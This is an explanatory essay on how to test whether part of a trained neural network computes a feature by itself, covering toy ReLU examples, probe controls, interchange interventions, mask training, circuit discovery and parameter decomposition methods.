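# Whether part of a trained neural network computes a feature on its own: what the claim means and how to test it

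## What the claim says

During training, part of an artificial neural network can come to compute whether an input has some property, such as whether two shapes in a picture touch or whether a square on a game board is occupied. People who work with these networks sometimes say that the part "decided on its own" to do this. The phrase combines claims about the finished network with claims about what happened during training, and evidence for one claim is often not evidence for another.

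### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a function made of many small units, or neurons. Each unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and usually a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed simple function to get its own activity. A common choice is ReLU (the rectified linear unit), which returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Units are usually arranged in layers. The input layer holds the raw data, the output layer gives the answer, and the layers between them are called hidden layers.

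Training sets a network's weights by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) uses half the sum of squared differences, E = ½ Σ (y − d)², where y is the actual activity of an output unit, d is the desired activity, and the sum runs over output units and training cases. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces E, Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε sets the step size and ∂E/∂w is the rate at which E changes as the weight increases. Backpropagation computes these derivatives for every weight in one pass from the output layer back to the input.

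Researchers have used the language of choice to describe the learning procedure since it was introduced. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that it "must decide under what circumstances the hidden units should be active", and Hinton (1992), in the *Scientific American* article *How Neural Networks Learn from Experience*, wrote that a hidden unit "can choose what it represents". Both are figures of speech, and both articles give the underlying arithmetic, in which a weight changes because a derivative is not zero. No unit has a goal or a view of the task. But the figures of speech correctly suggest that the task fixes the desired outputs and leaves the hidden activity open. In a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this point without describing any part of the network as an agent: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

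### Features and the parts that compute them

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge, and for the thing inside the network that stands for that property. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in a layer's activity and components of circuits as internal things the word can refer to. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the network's activity that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour tied to it. When testing the claim that part of a network computes a feature, it is safer to use the word only for the property of the input. If the part and the property share a name, it becomes hard to see what could make the claim false.

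A feature is a property that an input has or lacks. Its indicator function gives 1 when the input has the feature and 0 when it does not. "This part detects touching shapes" means that the part's activity, read in a stated way, matches the indicator function for touching shapes on a stated set of inputs.

The part is a subnetwork, meaning a subset of the network's weights or neurons with the rest switched off. A mask of zeros and ones records which weights or neurons belong to it. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) writes the subnetwork's weights as θ ⊙ m, the full list of weights θ multiplied entry by entry by the mask m. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) argues for masking weights rather than neurons, because two functions can share the same units but use different weights, and the units may do little more than carry signals. Researchers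 also use the term "circuits", which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines as subgraphs that implement specific algorithmic functions.

The claim requires one fixed mask that works across inputs. *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (2014) used a different kind of mask, a separate bit string for each picture that recorded which units of a ReLU network were active.

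Most people mean more by "computes" than matching the indicator function. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) gives two conditions for a model part to represent a concept: the part is active when the concept is present, and removing or altering the part takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction. A neuron meets only the first condition if it tracks the feature accurately but nothing downstream uses its activity.

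The claim is that at least one part of the network computes the feature, so it can be true even if other parts compute it too. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts, and Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can find a real causal pathway while missing others that contribute to the same behaviour.

### Five senses of "on its own"

A part may compute a feature "on its own" in any of these senses:

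- *Unrequested*: no training label or loss term specified the function by itself.
- *Unassigned*: no designer chose the weights that would carry it.
- *Independently trained*: the part's weight updates did not depend on what the rest of the network computed.
- *Self-sufficient*: the part still computes the function when the rest of the network is gone.
- *Separable*: removing the part damages its own function and spares others.

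Self-sufficiency and separability are properties of the trained network, so a tester can check them with the weights frozen and without knowing how the network was trained. The other three concern the network's history, and the final weights are not enough to determine whether they hold.

Unassigned is the easiest of the five to satisfy. In the perceptrons of the 1960s, as Rumelhart and colleagues note, people hand-set the input connections of the "feature analysers" between input and output. Once training sets the weights of hidden units from a random start, almost everything in those units is unassigned. One of the 1986 networks had six binary inputs and learned to report whether the pattern was symmetrical about its middle. Symmetry was the label, so the function was explicitly requested, but nobody chose the mechanism that emerged after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns. Two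 hidden units had weights of equal size and opposite sign on mirrored inputs, in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 on each side. A symmetrical pattern cancels to zero in both units, which leaves them off and lets the output unit come on. The ratio ensures that no other pattern cancels.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) gives a similar example. Its network learned the overall labels of Colored-MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. The experimenters then froze everything except the last layer and refitted that layer twice, once to report the digit and once the colour, with an L1 penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Only four of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer remained in use. Neurons 1, 10 and 27 were used for the digit and neuron 14 for the colour, a role nobody had assigned to it. The paper takes this as confirmation that different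 neurons model different features. That conclusion is slightly premature, because an L1 penalty tends to keep one of several neurons that carry the same information and drop the others, so the split may look cleaner than it is. The refit alone also does not show what the network would lose without neuron 14.

Saying that a feature was unrequested is a stronger claim, and the 1986 paper has an early example of this too. A network learned family relations as triples, such as (Colin, has-aunt, Jennifer), with a separate input unit and output unit for each of 24 people. After training on 100 of the 104 triples, one hidden unit mainly distinguished English from Italian people, another encoded generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of these features was in the labels. The evidence came from inspecting the weights and from the network's correct answers on the four triples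 left out of training.

Lepori and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained image networks on rules that join two properties, such as "one shape is inside the other and touches it", without labelling either property separately. Then they searched for a subnetwork that computed one property and ignored the other. In networks trained on a rule about number and contact, a small subnetwork computed contact, while the computation of number was more spread out. Several of their results, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from what the same search found in randomly initialised networks. So a network trained only on "A and B" may, but need not, contain a detector for A.

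A contact detector in such a network is a useful step towards the label, but networks can also learn features that don't help with the immediate prediction. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) studies such features in models that learn to predict the next item in a sequence. It counts a feature as useless at some point in the sequence if an optimal predictor of the next item could do without it. One example is an Othello square whose state doesn't affect which moves are legal next. Training can still produce a representation of that square, because the training signal for one position in the sequence also changes weights that serve other positions. "Unrequested" therefore covers both a needed intermediate step and a feature that the immediate answer does not need, and whoever makes the claim should specify which.

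### An eight-input example

A network small enough to work out by hand separates the remaining senses. It has three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(a + b − 1)

h2 = c

output = h1 + 2·h2

There are eight possible inputs.

| a | b | c | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
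| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The unit h1 is 1 in the two rows where a and b are both 1, and 0 in the other six. It is exactly the indicator function of "a and b". Training would see only the last column, the sum, which has no separate label for "a and b". If gradient descent arrived at these weights from that column, h1 would be unrequested and unassigned. (On paper it is assigned, of course, since somebody wrote the weights down.)

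The outputs alone would not reveal h1. Another network gives the same last column in every row:

output = ReLU(a + b − c − 1) + ReLU(a + b + c − 2) + 2c

Here one ReLU unit responds only to the input 1, 1, 0 and the other only to 1, 1, 1. Neither unit computes "a and b" on its own, but their sum does. The claim that a single neuron computes "a and b" is therefore true of one network and false of the other, and no test that only compares inputs with outputs could tell the two networks apart.

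In the original network, h1 is both self-sufficient and separable. Removing h2 leaves h1 as the output, which is still correct for "a and b". Removing h1 leaves 2c, which keeps c intact but loses "a and b". A part can also have only one of these properties. The single weight from a to h1 is separable, because setting it to zero turns h1 into ReLU(b − 1), which is always 0, so the network loses "a and b" and keeps c. But the weight is not self-sufficient, because it carries no information about b. If h1 is replaced with two identical copies, each feeding the output with weight ½, then each copy is self-sufficient but not separable, because the other copy still computes "a and b" when one is removed.

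Intuition is least reliable about independent training. Suppose that training has already found h1, with its output weight of 1, while the weight from h2 to the output is still 0 instead of 2. In the row 1, 1, 0 the output is correctly 1. In the row 1, 1, 1 the output is 1 but the label is 3, an error of −2. In the other six rows h1 is inactive, so no error reaches its incoming weights (taking the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0, as usual). With the squared loss above, ∂E/∂w is −2 for the weights from a and b and for the bias. One step with ε = 0.1 raises the two weights from 1 to 1.2 and the bias from −1 to −0.8. Now h1 gives 1.6 when both a and b are 1, and 0.4 when only one of them is.

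Before the step, h1 was a perfect detector, and the network's only fault was in how it handled c. The step still changed h1, so that it no longer computes its function exactly. If the weight from h2 had already been 2, every error would have been zero and h1 would not have changed. So h1 can be unrequested, unassigned, self-sufficient and separable without being independently trained.

This does not depend on the particular numbers. If h1 had its own output and labels, its updates would depend only on its own error, but "a and b" would then be requested. Csordás and colleagues came close to this when they trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The networks learned addition twice, in largely separate weights. If a part feeds a shared output, a claim that it is both unrequested and independently trained is doubtful, because the error that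 reaches it ordinarily includes the other parts' errors.

### The order of a test

A tester takes the steps in a fixed order, since each one relies on those before it.

1. State the feature, the set of inputs and the readout (the rule that turns activity into a yes or no), and say which senses of "on its own" are at stake.
2. Freeze the trained network and look for a candidate part. Learning a mask is itself a kind of training, and it can carve a detector out of weights that did not contain one, so the search needs a control.
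3. Run the part alone for self-sufficiency. Then remove it from the full network for separability, measuring other functions as well as the part's own.
4. Go back through saved copies of the network from earlier in training, to see when the part formed and whether it changed along with the rest.
5. If no label specified the function, trace which terms of the loss moved the weights towards it.
6. Check whether the part's neurons also carry other features, as they do under superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons. If they do, repeat the running and removal with directions in the layer's activity in place of whole neurons.

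## Fixing the feature, the inputs and the readout before testing

Testing the claim "this part detects touching shapes" requires first fixing a definition of the feature, a range of inputs, a readout and a tolerated error. If any of these is left open, a defender can adjust it after a bad result to save the claim. If the part misses shapes that meet only at a corner, the defender can say that such shapes don't count as touching. If it fails on large pictures, they can restrict the claim to small ones. If its activity doesn't match the feature, they can try a cleverer readout, and if the result is still only 80% correct, they can call that good enough.

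### The definition and the range of inputs

The definition should settle borderline cases by a rule that someone else could apply. For contact, the rule might be that a pixel of one shape shares an edge with a pixel of the other. The definition should also separate the feature from properties that usually accompany it. Touching shapes tend to have centres close together, so on ordinary pictures a part that responds to the distance between centres could be mistaken for a contact detector. The test set therefore needs large shapes that touch although their centres are far apart, and small shapes that are close together but don't touch. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists this need for carefully chosen data among the weaknesses of probes, the readouts that an investigator trains on a network's internal activity.

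The range of inputs can change which function a part appears to compute. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) gives an example where the target is (o1 and o2) or o3, and each of the three is a yes-or-no comparison. A proposed account of the network failed on the full set of inputs but held up well on a subset. In most of that subset, "o1 and o2" was false, which reduces the target to o3. On those inputs, a part that copies o3 can't be distinguished from one that computes the whole formula. If the three comparisons are independent and each is true half the time, the copy is wrong on only one in eight cases even on the full set, when o1 and o2 are true and o3 is false.

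A tester who reports only the inputs on which a claim held can make almost any claim look true. The paper guards against this by training a classifier to predict whether the claim will hold on untested inputs. Unlike a list of past successes, this gives a rule for where the claim holds that can be tested on new inputs and found wrong.

A narrow range of inputs is acceptable if the tester states it before testing. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a task in which a child or a network sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and judges whether the pairs either both match or both differ. If it succeeds with faces but fails when arrows replace them, its internal variable represents sameness of faces at best, and the claim that it computes "same" was too broad.

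### Rare features and tolerated error

Accuracy is a poor measure for a rare feature. Suppose a feature occurs in 1% of inputs, and a detector fires on 90% of the inputs that have it (its recall) and 1% of the inputs that lack it (its false-alarm rate). Out of 10,000 inputs, the detector fires on 90 of the 100 that have the feature and 99 of the 9,900 that lack it. It is right on 9,891 inputs, an accuracy of 98.9%, while a rule that always outputs "no" has an accuracy of 99%. Only 90 of the 189 inputs on which the detector fires have the feature, so its precision is about 48%.

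Testing on equal numbers of inputs with and without the feature hides the problem. The same detector then has an accuracy of 94.5% and a precision of 98.9%. Recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in both tests, which makes them the figures to fix in advance. Precision follows from them and the base rate p:

precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

With p at 1% and recall at 90%, a precision of 90% requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, a tenth of the rate of the detector above. The tester can still add positive cases to measure recall well. The standard error on a recall of 90% is three percentage points with 100 positive cases and about one with 1,000.

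The network's output also needs a tolerance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) counts a simplified causal model as a faithful interpretation of a circuit if its output stays within a stated distance η of the circuit's. The eight-input network from the previous section outputs h1 + 2c. The description "output = 2c" leaves out "a and b" altogether but is never wrong by more than 1, so it would count as faithful for any η above 1.

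Tolerance also affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose a part fires on one particular pair of shapes that don't touch. Either the part computes contact and makes an error, or it computes "contact, or this pair" and makes none. Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar case and note that the description that includes the exception fits better, while the other is simpler and may predict more. The part can be said to misrepresent something only if the simpler description takes priority. The tester has to decide which description takes priority before seeing the exceptions, because otherwise every failure can be added to the definition.

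### How much the readout can do by itself

A readout can perform the computation that the claim credits to the network. Take a part that carries two bits, a and b, and does nothing to them. The rule (a + b)/2 − 1/4 turns them into a number close to the indicator function of "a and b":

| a | b | (a + b)/2 − 1/4 | a and b | exactly one of a, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
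| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 0 |

The rule is off by exactly 1/4 in every row, and answering "yes" when its output is above 1/2 always gives the correct value of AND. A linear probe trained on this part would be 100% accurate even though the part has computed nothing.

The last column is XOR, which no linear rule can produce. Any rule of the form g = ua + vb + w satisfies g(0,0) + g(1,1) = g(0,1) + g(1,0), because both sides equal u + v + 2w. To produce XOR with a threshold t, both values on the left would have to be below t and both on the right above it, so the sums couldn't be equal. A linear rule with a threshold can get at most three of the four rows right. If a linear probe classifies XOR perfectly, something between the input and the probe must have combined a and b non-linearly.

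A linear probe can read XOR from a layer in which no unit computes it. For example, if a layer holds a, b and h1 = ReLU(a + b − 1), the probe can read XOR as a + b − 2·h1. Untrained ReLU units with random weights can also supply the non-linear step. A probe's score is therefore hard to interpret until the tester has trained the same kind of probe on the part's inputs and on the network before training. Where possible, it is better to use the weights the next layer already applies to the part than to train a readout.

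### Controls for probes

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. The probes used these numbers to predict the word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

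A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units did about as well on the real tags (97.3%) but scored 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units kept the real-tag score at 97.2% and lowered the random-tag score to 80.6%, while dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably raise selectivity. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

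Later papers questioned what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same tag in a control task. The best model for the control task therefore only memorises each word's tag, which makes real tagging a different kind of problem. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. That gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a representation can't contain information about random labels. That assumption looks weak, because the labels depend on word identity, which a language model's activity normally carries.

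The idea is still in use, and Barez and colleagues present selectivity as a standard check on probe accuracy. Recent work designs the control around the shortcut most likely to mislead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate internal states that lead to success when copied into another run from states that don't. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Against the shuffled labels, all 50 probes in the main analysis had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. These figures are in AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly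 chosen negative one. For a contact detector, the equivalent would be to shuffle the labels among pictures in which the shapes' centres are the same distance apart.

### Matching the network to an algorithm

Sharkey and colleagues point out that even a selective probe may detect only a correlate that the network doesn't use. Causal abstraction tests whether the network uses the feature. The investigator writes a simple algorithm with the feature as an intermediate variable, changes that variable in the algorithm and the matching part of the network, and checks whether both give the same output.

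The usual change is a swap, called an interchange intervention, which replaces an internal value from one input (the base) with its value from another (the source). For example, suppose the algorithm is "compute a AND b, then add 2c", and the first network, whose output is h1 + 2·h2, runs on the base input 1, 1, 0. When h1 is replaced with its value on the source input 0, 1, 0, the network outputs 0, which matches the algorithm's prediction. The two agree on all 64 ordered pairs of inputs, so the interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%.

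The same test distinguishes this network from the one that splits "a and b" between the units ReLU(a + b − c − 1) and ReLU(a + b + c − 2). With base 1, 1, 1 and source 0, 0, 0, swapping only the first of those units leaves the output at 3, but the algorithm gives 2. Swapping both units together matches the algorithm for every pair of base and source inputs. Assigning separate groups of units to separate variables in this way gives a *constructive* abstraction. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that the assignment matters because looser definitions can show that the network and algorithm agree under intervention without showing where the network represents each variable.

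Trained networks rarely represent a variable in a single, separate group of neurons, so researchers first pass a layer's activity through an invertible function called the alignment map. They then swap some of the resulting coordinates with those from another input and map back. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains the map until the network's outputs under these swaps match the algorithm's. The map is part of the readout, so it raises the same worry as a powerful probe, which is that it may compute the feature itself.

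Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map may be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the set of inputs is countable, that different inputs produce different activity in each layer, that every output is reachable from each layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Roughly, activity that differs for every input identifies the input, so an unlimited map can in effect run the algorithm itself. It can compute the algorithm's variable from the activity and, after a swap, set the activity to a value that leads to whatever output the algorithm predicts.

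The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task. Language models from the Pythia family had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. With non-linear maps, models with random weights reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. The maps also aligned the algorithm with two small trained models that never learned the task, though less accurately. So a perfect score under a flexible map doesn't show that training put the variable in the network.

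Some limits to this result come from the same paper. When the training and test sentences used different names, the learned map failed on the test sentences. Linear maps followed the model's performance over training much more closely than non-linear maps did. Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to take this as support for linear encoding but can't justify that inference formally. Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition of implementation, relative to a chosen class of maps, but they argue that some true claims of implementation explain nothing. A good explanation should predict what the network will do on new inputs or after further training, and a map contrived for one set of inputs helps little with either.

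This reply is persuasive, but it means a swap test is informative only on inputs unlike those used to train the map. It also doesn't settle which maps to allow. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, but they cite conflicting results on whether a network trained on Othello games represents the board linearly.

Restricting the map to linear functions does not fully solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a linear map can combine two unrelated directions in a layer's activity. For example, a language model might have one direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, and a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing weights. A linear map can select the direction halfway between the two. Swapping activity along that direction between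 two inputs that differ in gender then also shifts the value for verb number. If both properties take the values −1 and +1, the swap can move number from −1 (singular) to 0, just short of plural. A stronger gender signal, or a map that stretches as well as rotates, can move it past 0. The test would then wrongly indicate that the model has a variable that turns gender into verb number.

The paper found the effect in real models. In Llama 3.1 8B, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation located a "carry the one" variable for two-digit addition, which the model could plausibly compute. Removing the variable's two dimensions lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The dimensions that passed the swap test were therefore barely needed, although the paper acknowledges that other components may compensate for a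 removal. A part can seem to be active at the right times and to have the right effects even if the network itself doesn't connect the two, so the tester should also check for that connection.

### Whether features are the network's own units

The carry variable is also relevant to a wider dispute about whether the features researchers find in a network are basic units of its computation, like variables in a program, or only properties that people can name. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two corresponding research strategies. In reverse engineering, researchers split the network into components and then study what each one does. In concept-based work, they start with human concepts and look for components that match them.

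The argument for reverse engineering is that networks may not use human concepts. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). People might do this with carries, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only afterwards. Someone who searched that network for a carry variable might have found something that correlated with one, even though the network used a different method. But there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts, and Sharkey and colleagues say that current methods for doing so lack solid theoretical foundations.

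In the second small network, "a and b" is a good description of the pair of units only on the original eight inputs. On those inputs, the pair is equally well described as one "a and b" detector or as two detectors of single cases. But if c may also be 2, then with a and b both 1 and c at 2, the pair sums to 2, while h1 in the first network stays at 1.

Testing whether a part computes a given property of the input doesn't require resolving the dispute, because a part can compute the property even if reverse engineering would divide that part further. The stronger claim, that the property is one of the network's own units, requires evidence that a division of the network with the property as a unit predicts the network's behaviour better than other divisions do, on inputs where they make different predictions.

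### A claim that could fail

A testable claim might take this form:

> The test inputs come from [procedure], and [rule] defines the feature. [Readout chosen before the test] detects the feature from the activity of [subnetwork] with recall of at least [r] and a false-alarm rate of at most [f]. The same kind of readout does worse by at least [margin] on the subnetwork's inputs and on the untrained network. Swapping the subnetwork's activity between two inputs changes the network's output as [algorithm] predicts in at least [q] of the pairs not used to find the subnetwork or its readout.

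For a network trained to recognise pictures in which one shape is inside another and touches it, the inputs could be new pictures of two shapes, with the shapes touching by the shared-edge rule in 1% of the pictures. The readout could be a fixed threshold on one unit's activity. It would need a recall of at least 90%, a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%, and a margin of 20 points of recall at that false-alarm rate. For the swap, the tester would run the network on a picture in which one shape is inside the other without touching it, and replace the subnetwork's activity with its activity on a picture in which the shapes touch. The network's output should change from "no" to "yes" in at least 90% of such pairs. The claim would be refuted by a recall of 85%, an equally good readout from the untrained network, or swaps that usually left the output at "no".

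## Finding a candidate part without creating it by the search

A testable claim names a particular subnetwork, so the tester has to find one first. Trying them all is hopeless, because a network with n weights has 2ⁿ possible masks. Researchers mostly use three kinds of search instead. Mask training looks for weights that compute a feature the tester has labelled. Circuit discovery starts from something the whole network does and looks for the connections that this behaviour depends on. Parameter decomposition splits all the weights into pieces without reference to any feature, and the tester then looks for a piece that matches. (Pruning by weight size and clustering of weights also produce subnetworks, but neither aims at a stated function.)

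All three adjust something until a score improves, so any of them can create the part that it then reports.

### Training a mask

The procedure of Csordás and colleagues has five steps:

1. Freeze the trained weights and collect labelled examples of the feature.
2. Give each weight wᵢ a keep-probability pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)), where lᵢ is an adjustable number. Every pᵢ starts at 0.9.
3. For each weight, draw a one with probability pᵢ and otherwise a zero. Multiply the weights by their draws and run the network.
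4. Add a size penalty, α Σ lᵢ, to the loss on the feature task, and use gradient descent to adjust the lᵢ.
5. When training ends, keep the weights with pᵢ above 0.5 and set the others to zero.

Each draw has to be 0 or 1, because a fractional mask could rescale the weights, and the search would then be changing the network's function instead of selecting part of the network. A jump from 0 to 1 has no useful derivative, so the procedure computes a smooth number between 0 and 1 from lᵢ and random noise, rounds it to get the draw, and computes the gradient as if the rounding had not happened. Csordás and colleagues usually drew four to eight masks per batch to get better gradient estimates. They found that the probabilities generally ended up close to 0 or 1, so the exact threshold hardly matters.

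The size penalty matters more. Suppose a search for "a and b" in the eight-input network from the first section, with output h1 + 2·h2, uses a simpler penalty of λ for each weight kept. The correct mask keeps four numbers (the two weights into h1, its bias and its output weight), so it makes no errors and has a penalty of 4λ. A mask that keeps nothing always outputs 0, which is off by 1 on two of the eight inputs, an average loss of 1/8. The correct mask therefore scores better only if λ is below 1/32. If "a and b" held for a fraction f of the inputs, the limit would be f/8, or 0.00125 for a feature that occurs in 1% of them, so a penalty that works for a common feature can remove the detector for a rare one. Functions also differ in how many weights they need. In a network that Csordás and colleagues trained to add and multiply, the mask for multiplication kept 3.8 times as many weights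 as the one for addition.

Mask training searches directly for the feature in question, at the level of single weights, and returns a part the tester can run alone. Its weakness is that the feature's labels guide the search. An unrequested feature also has no output of its own, so the tester has to attach a readout. If the tester trains the readout along with the mask, either the masked network or the readout may be computing the feature.

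### Searching for a circuit

Circuit discovery treats the network as a graph whose nodes are neurons or larger components. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the larger components are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which are layers of ordinary neurons. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) measures a circuit's error as the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the full network's.

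Automated methods can't test every subgraph, so they score components or connections individually. A typical program replaces the value a connection carries with zero, or with its value on another input, and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below a threshold, the program deletes the connection. For example, if the two inputs are pictures that differ only in whether two shapes touch, the program keeps the connections that carry this difference to the output.

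This search needs no labels for hidden activity. It also excludes neurons that track the feature but don't affect the answer, which helps when the claim is that the network uses the feature. But it will miss a feature that the network computes and doesn't need for the current answer.

Scoring parts individually fails when they are redundant. Suppose two identical units compute "a and b", and the network outputs "yes" if either is active. Removing one unit from the intact network never changes the output, so a method that scores units by removing them one at a time discards both and loses the detector. A method that deletes units as it goes drops the first one it tests and keeps the second, so the order of testing determines which unit is in the circuit. When two units cancel each other out, removing either one changes the output but removing both does not, so a search for the largest removable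 set would discard both.

The size of the components also affects the result. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) extracted a circuit for each individual example of a task. When the units were whole components, the circuits were mostly the same across examples, and removing the recurring set lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size. But circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, so they were not specific to their tasks. When the units were individual neurons, the circuits were task-specific but varied from one example to the next. Neither result fits the claim that one fixed part computes one function.

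### Splitting the weights into components

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, or APD. It writes the network's full list of weights as a sum of several lists of the same length, the components. A component can hold a fraction of a weight, so unlike two separate masks, two components can divide a single weight between them. APD trains the components on three objectives:

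- *Faithfulness.* The components must add up to the original weights. Otherwise they could reproduce the network's outputs through a computation that the network doesn't perform.
- *Minimality.* On any one input, a few components must be enough to reproduce the output. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, adds up the k most important, and penalises any difference between their output and the network's.
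- *Simplicity.* The active components should span few layers and have low rank. A matrix of rank one responds to a single direction in one layer's activity and writes to a single direction in the next.

The eight-input network shows why simplicity is necessary. With the biases left in place, as in APD, one component can hold the weights into and out of h1 and another those into and out of h2. The first is needed on the two inputs where "a and b" holds, and the second on the four where c is 1, so an input needs 0.75 components on average. Treating the whole network as a single component lowers this average to 0.625, because that component is needed only on the five inputs with a non-zero output. However, the split network has a lower average active rank per input. Each of its two components has a total rank of 2, which gives an average of 1.5, while the undivided network has a total rank of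 3 (two for the incoming weights and one for the outgoing), which gives an average of 1.875.

APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with a small error, but it was hard to apply to anything larger. Each component took as much memory as the original network, and the method worked only when its settings, including k, were within a narrow range. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the full-size components with rank-one pieces of single weight matrices. Instead of choosing k, the method trains a small function to predict each piece's importance on each input, from 0 to 1. It then multiplies each piece by a random number between its predicted importance and 1, and requires the network's output to stay the same. A piece with importance 0 can therefore shrink by any amount, or be removed entirely.

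The method has four loss terms. The first, faithfulness, is the same as in APD. Two reconstruction terms penalise changes in the output when pieces are randomly shrunk, one in all layers together and the other in one layer at a time. The fourth term penalises importance. Without it, the method could assign every piece full importance and never remove anything.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They kept the random shrinking and added an adversary, which uses gradient ascent to find the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal does the most damage. This is a harder test. Suppose 1,000 such pieces each shift the output by a tiny amount ε, half up and half down, and the effects add. Removing each piece with probability ½ typically shifts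 the output by only about 16ε, because most of the effects cancel, but an adversary that removes only the pieces pushing one way shifts it by 500ε.

The objective has five terms. The random and adversarial reconstruction terms require that the unimportant pieces be dispensable in any combination. The importance penalty is the same as before. A new penalty on how often a piece is important favors splitting pieces that serve unrelated inputs. The last term penalizes the size of the remainder, which is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces. Even so, some pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations.

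The decomposition had about 10,000 pieces in use, and an average of 205 were important at each position in a text. On new text, the original model had a loss of 2.71. Random shrinking raised this to 2.84, and keeping only the pieces with an importance above 0.5 raised it to 3.02, which the original model had reached after 8% of its training compute. The adversary did far more damage. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, was 0.83 after 20 steps of the adversary's search and 25.3 after 160.

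A post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that the adversarial results cast doubt on the subnetworks that most other methods find, because those methods remove parts at random or look for the largest set they can remove. The criticism is fair, but a longer adversarial search also breaks the paper's own decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable. If so, a tester would need to say in advance how strong an adversary the part must withstand.

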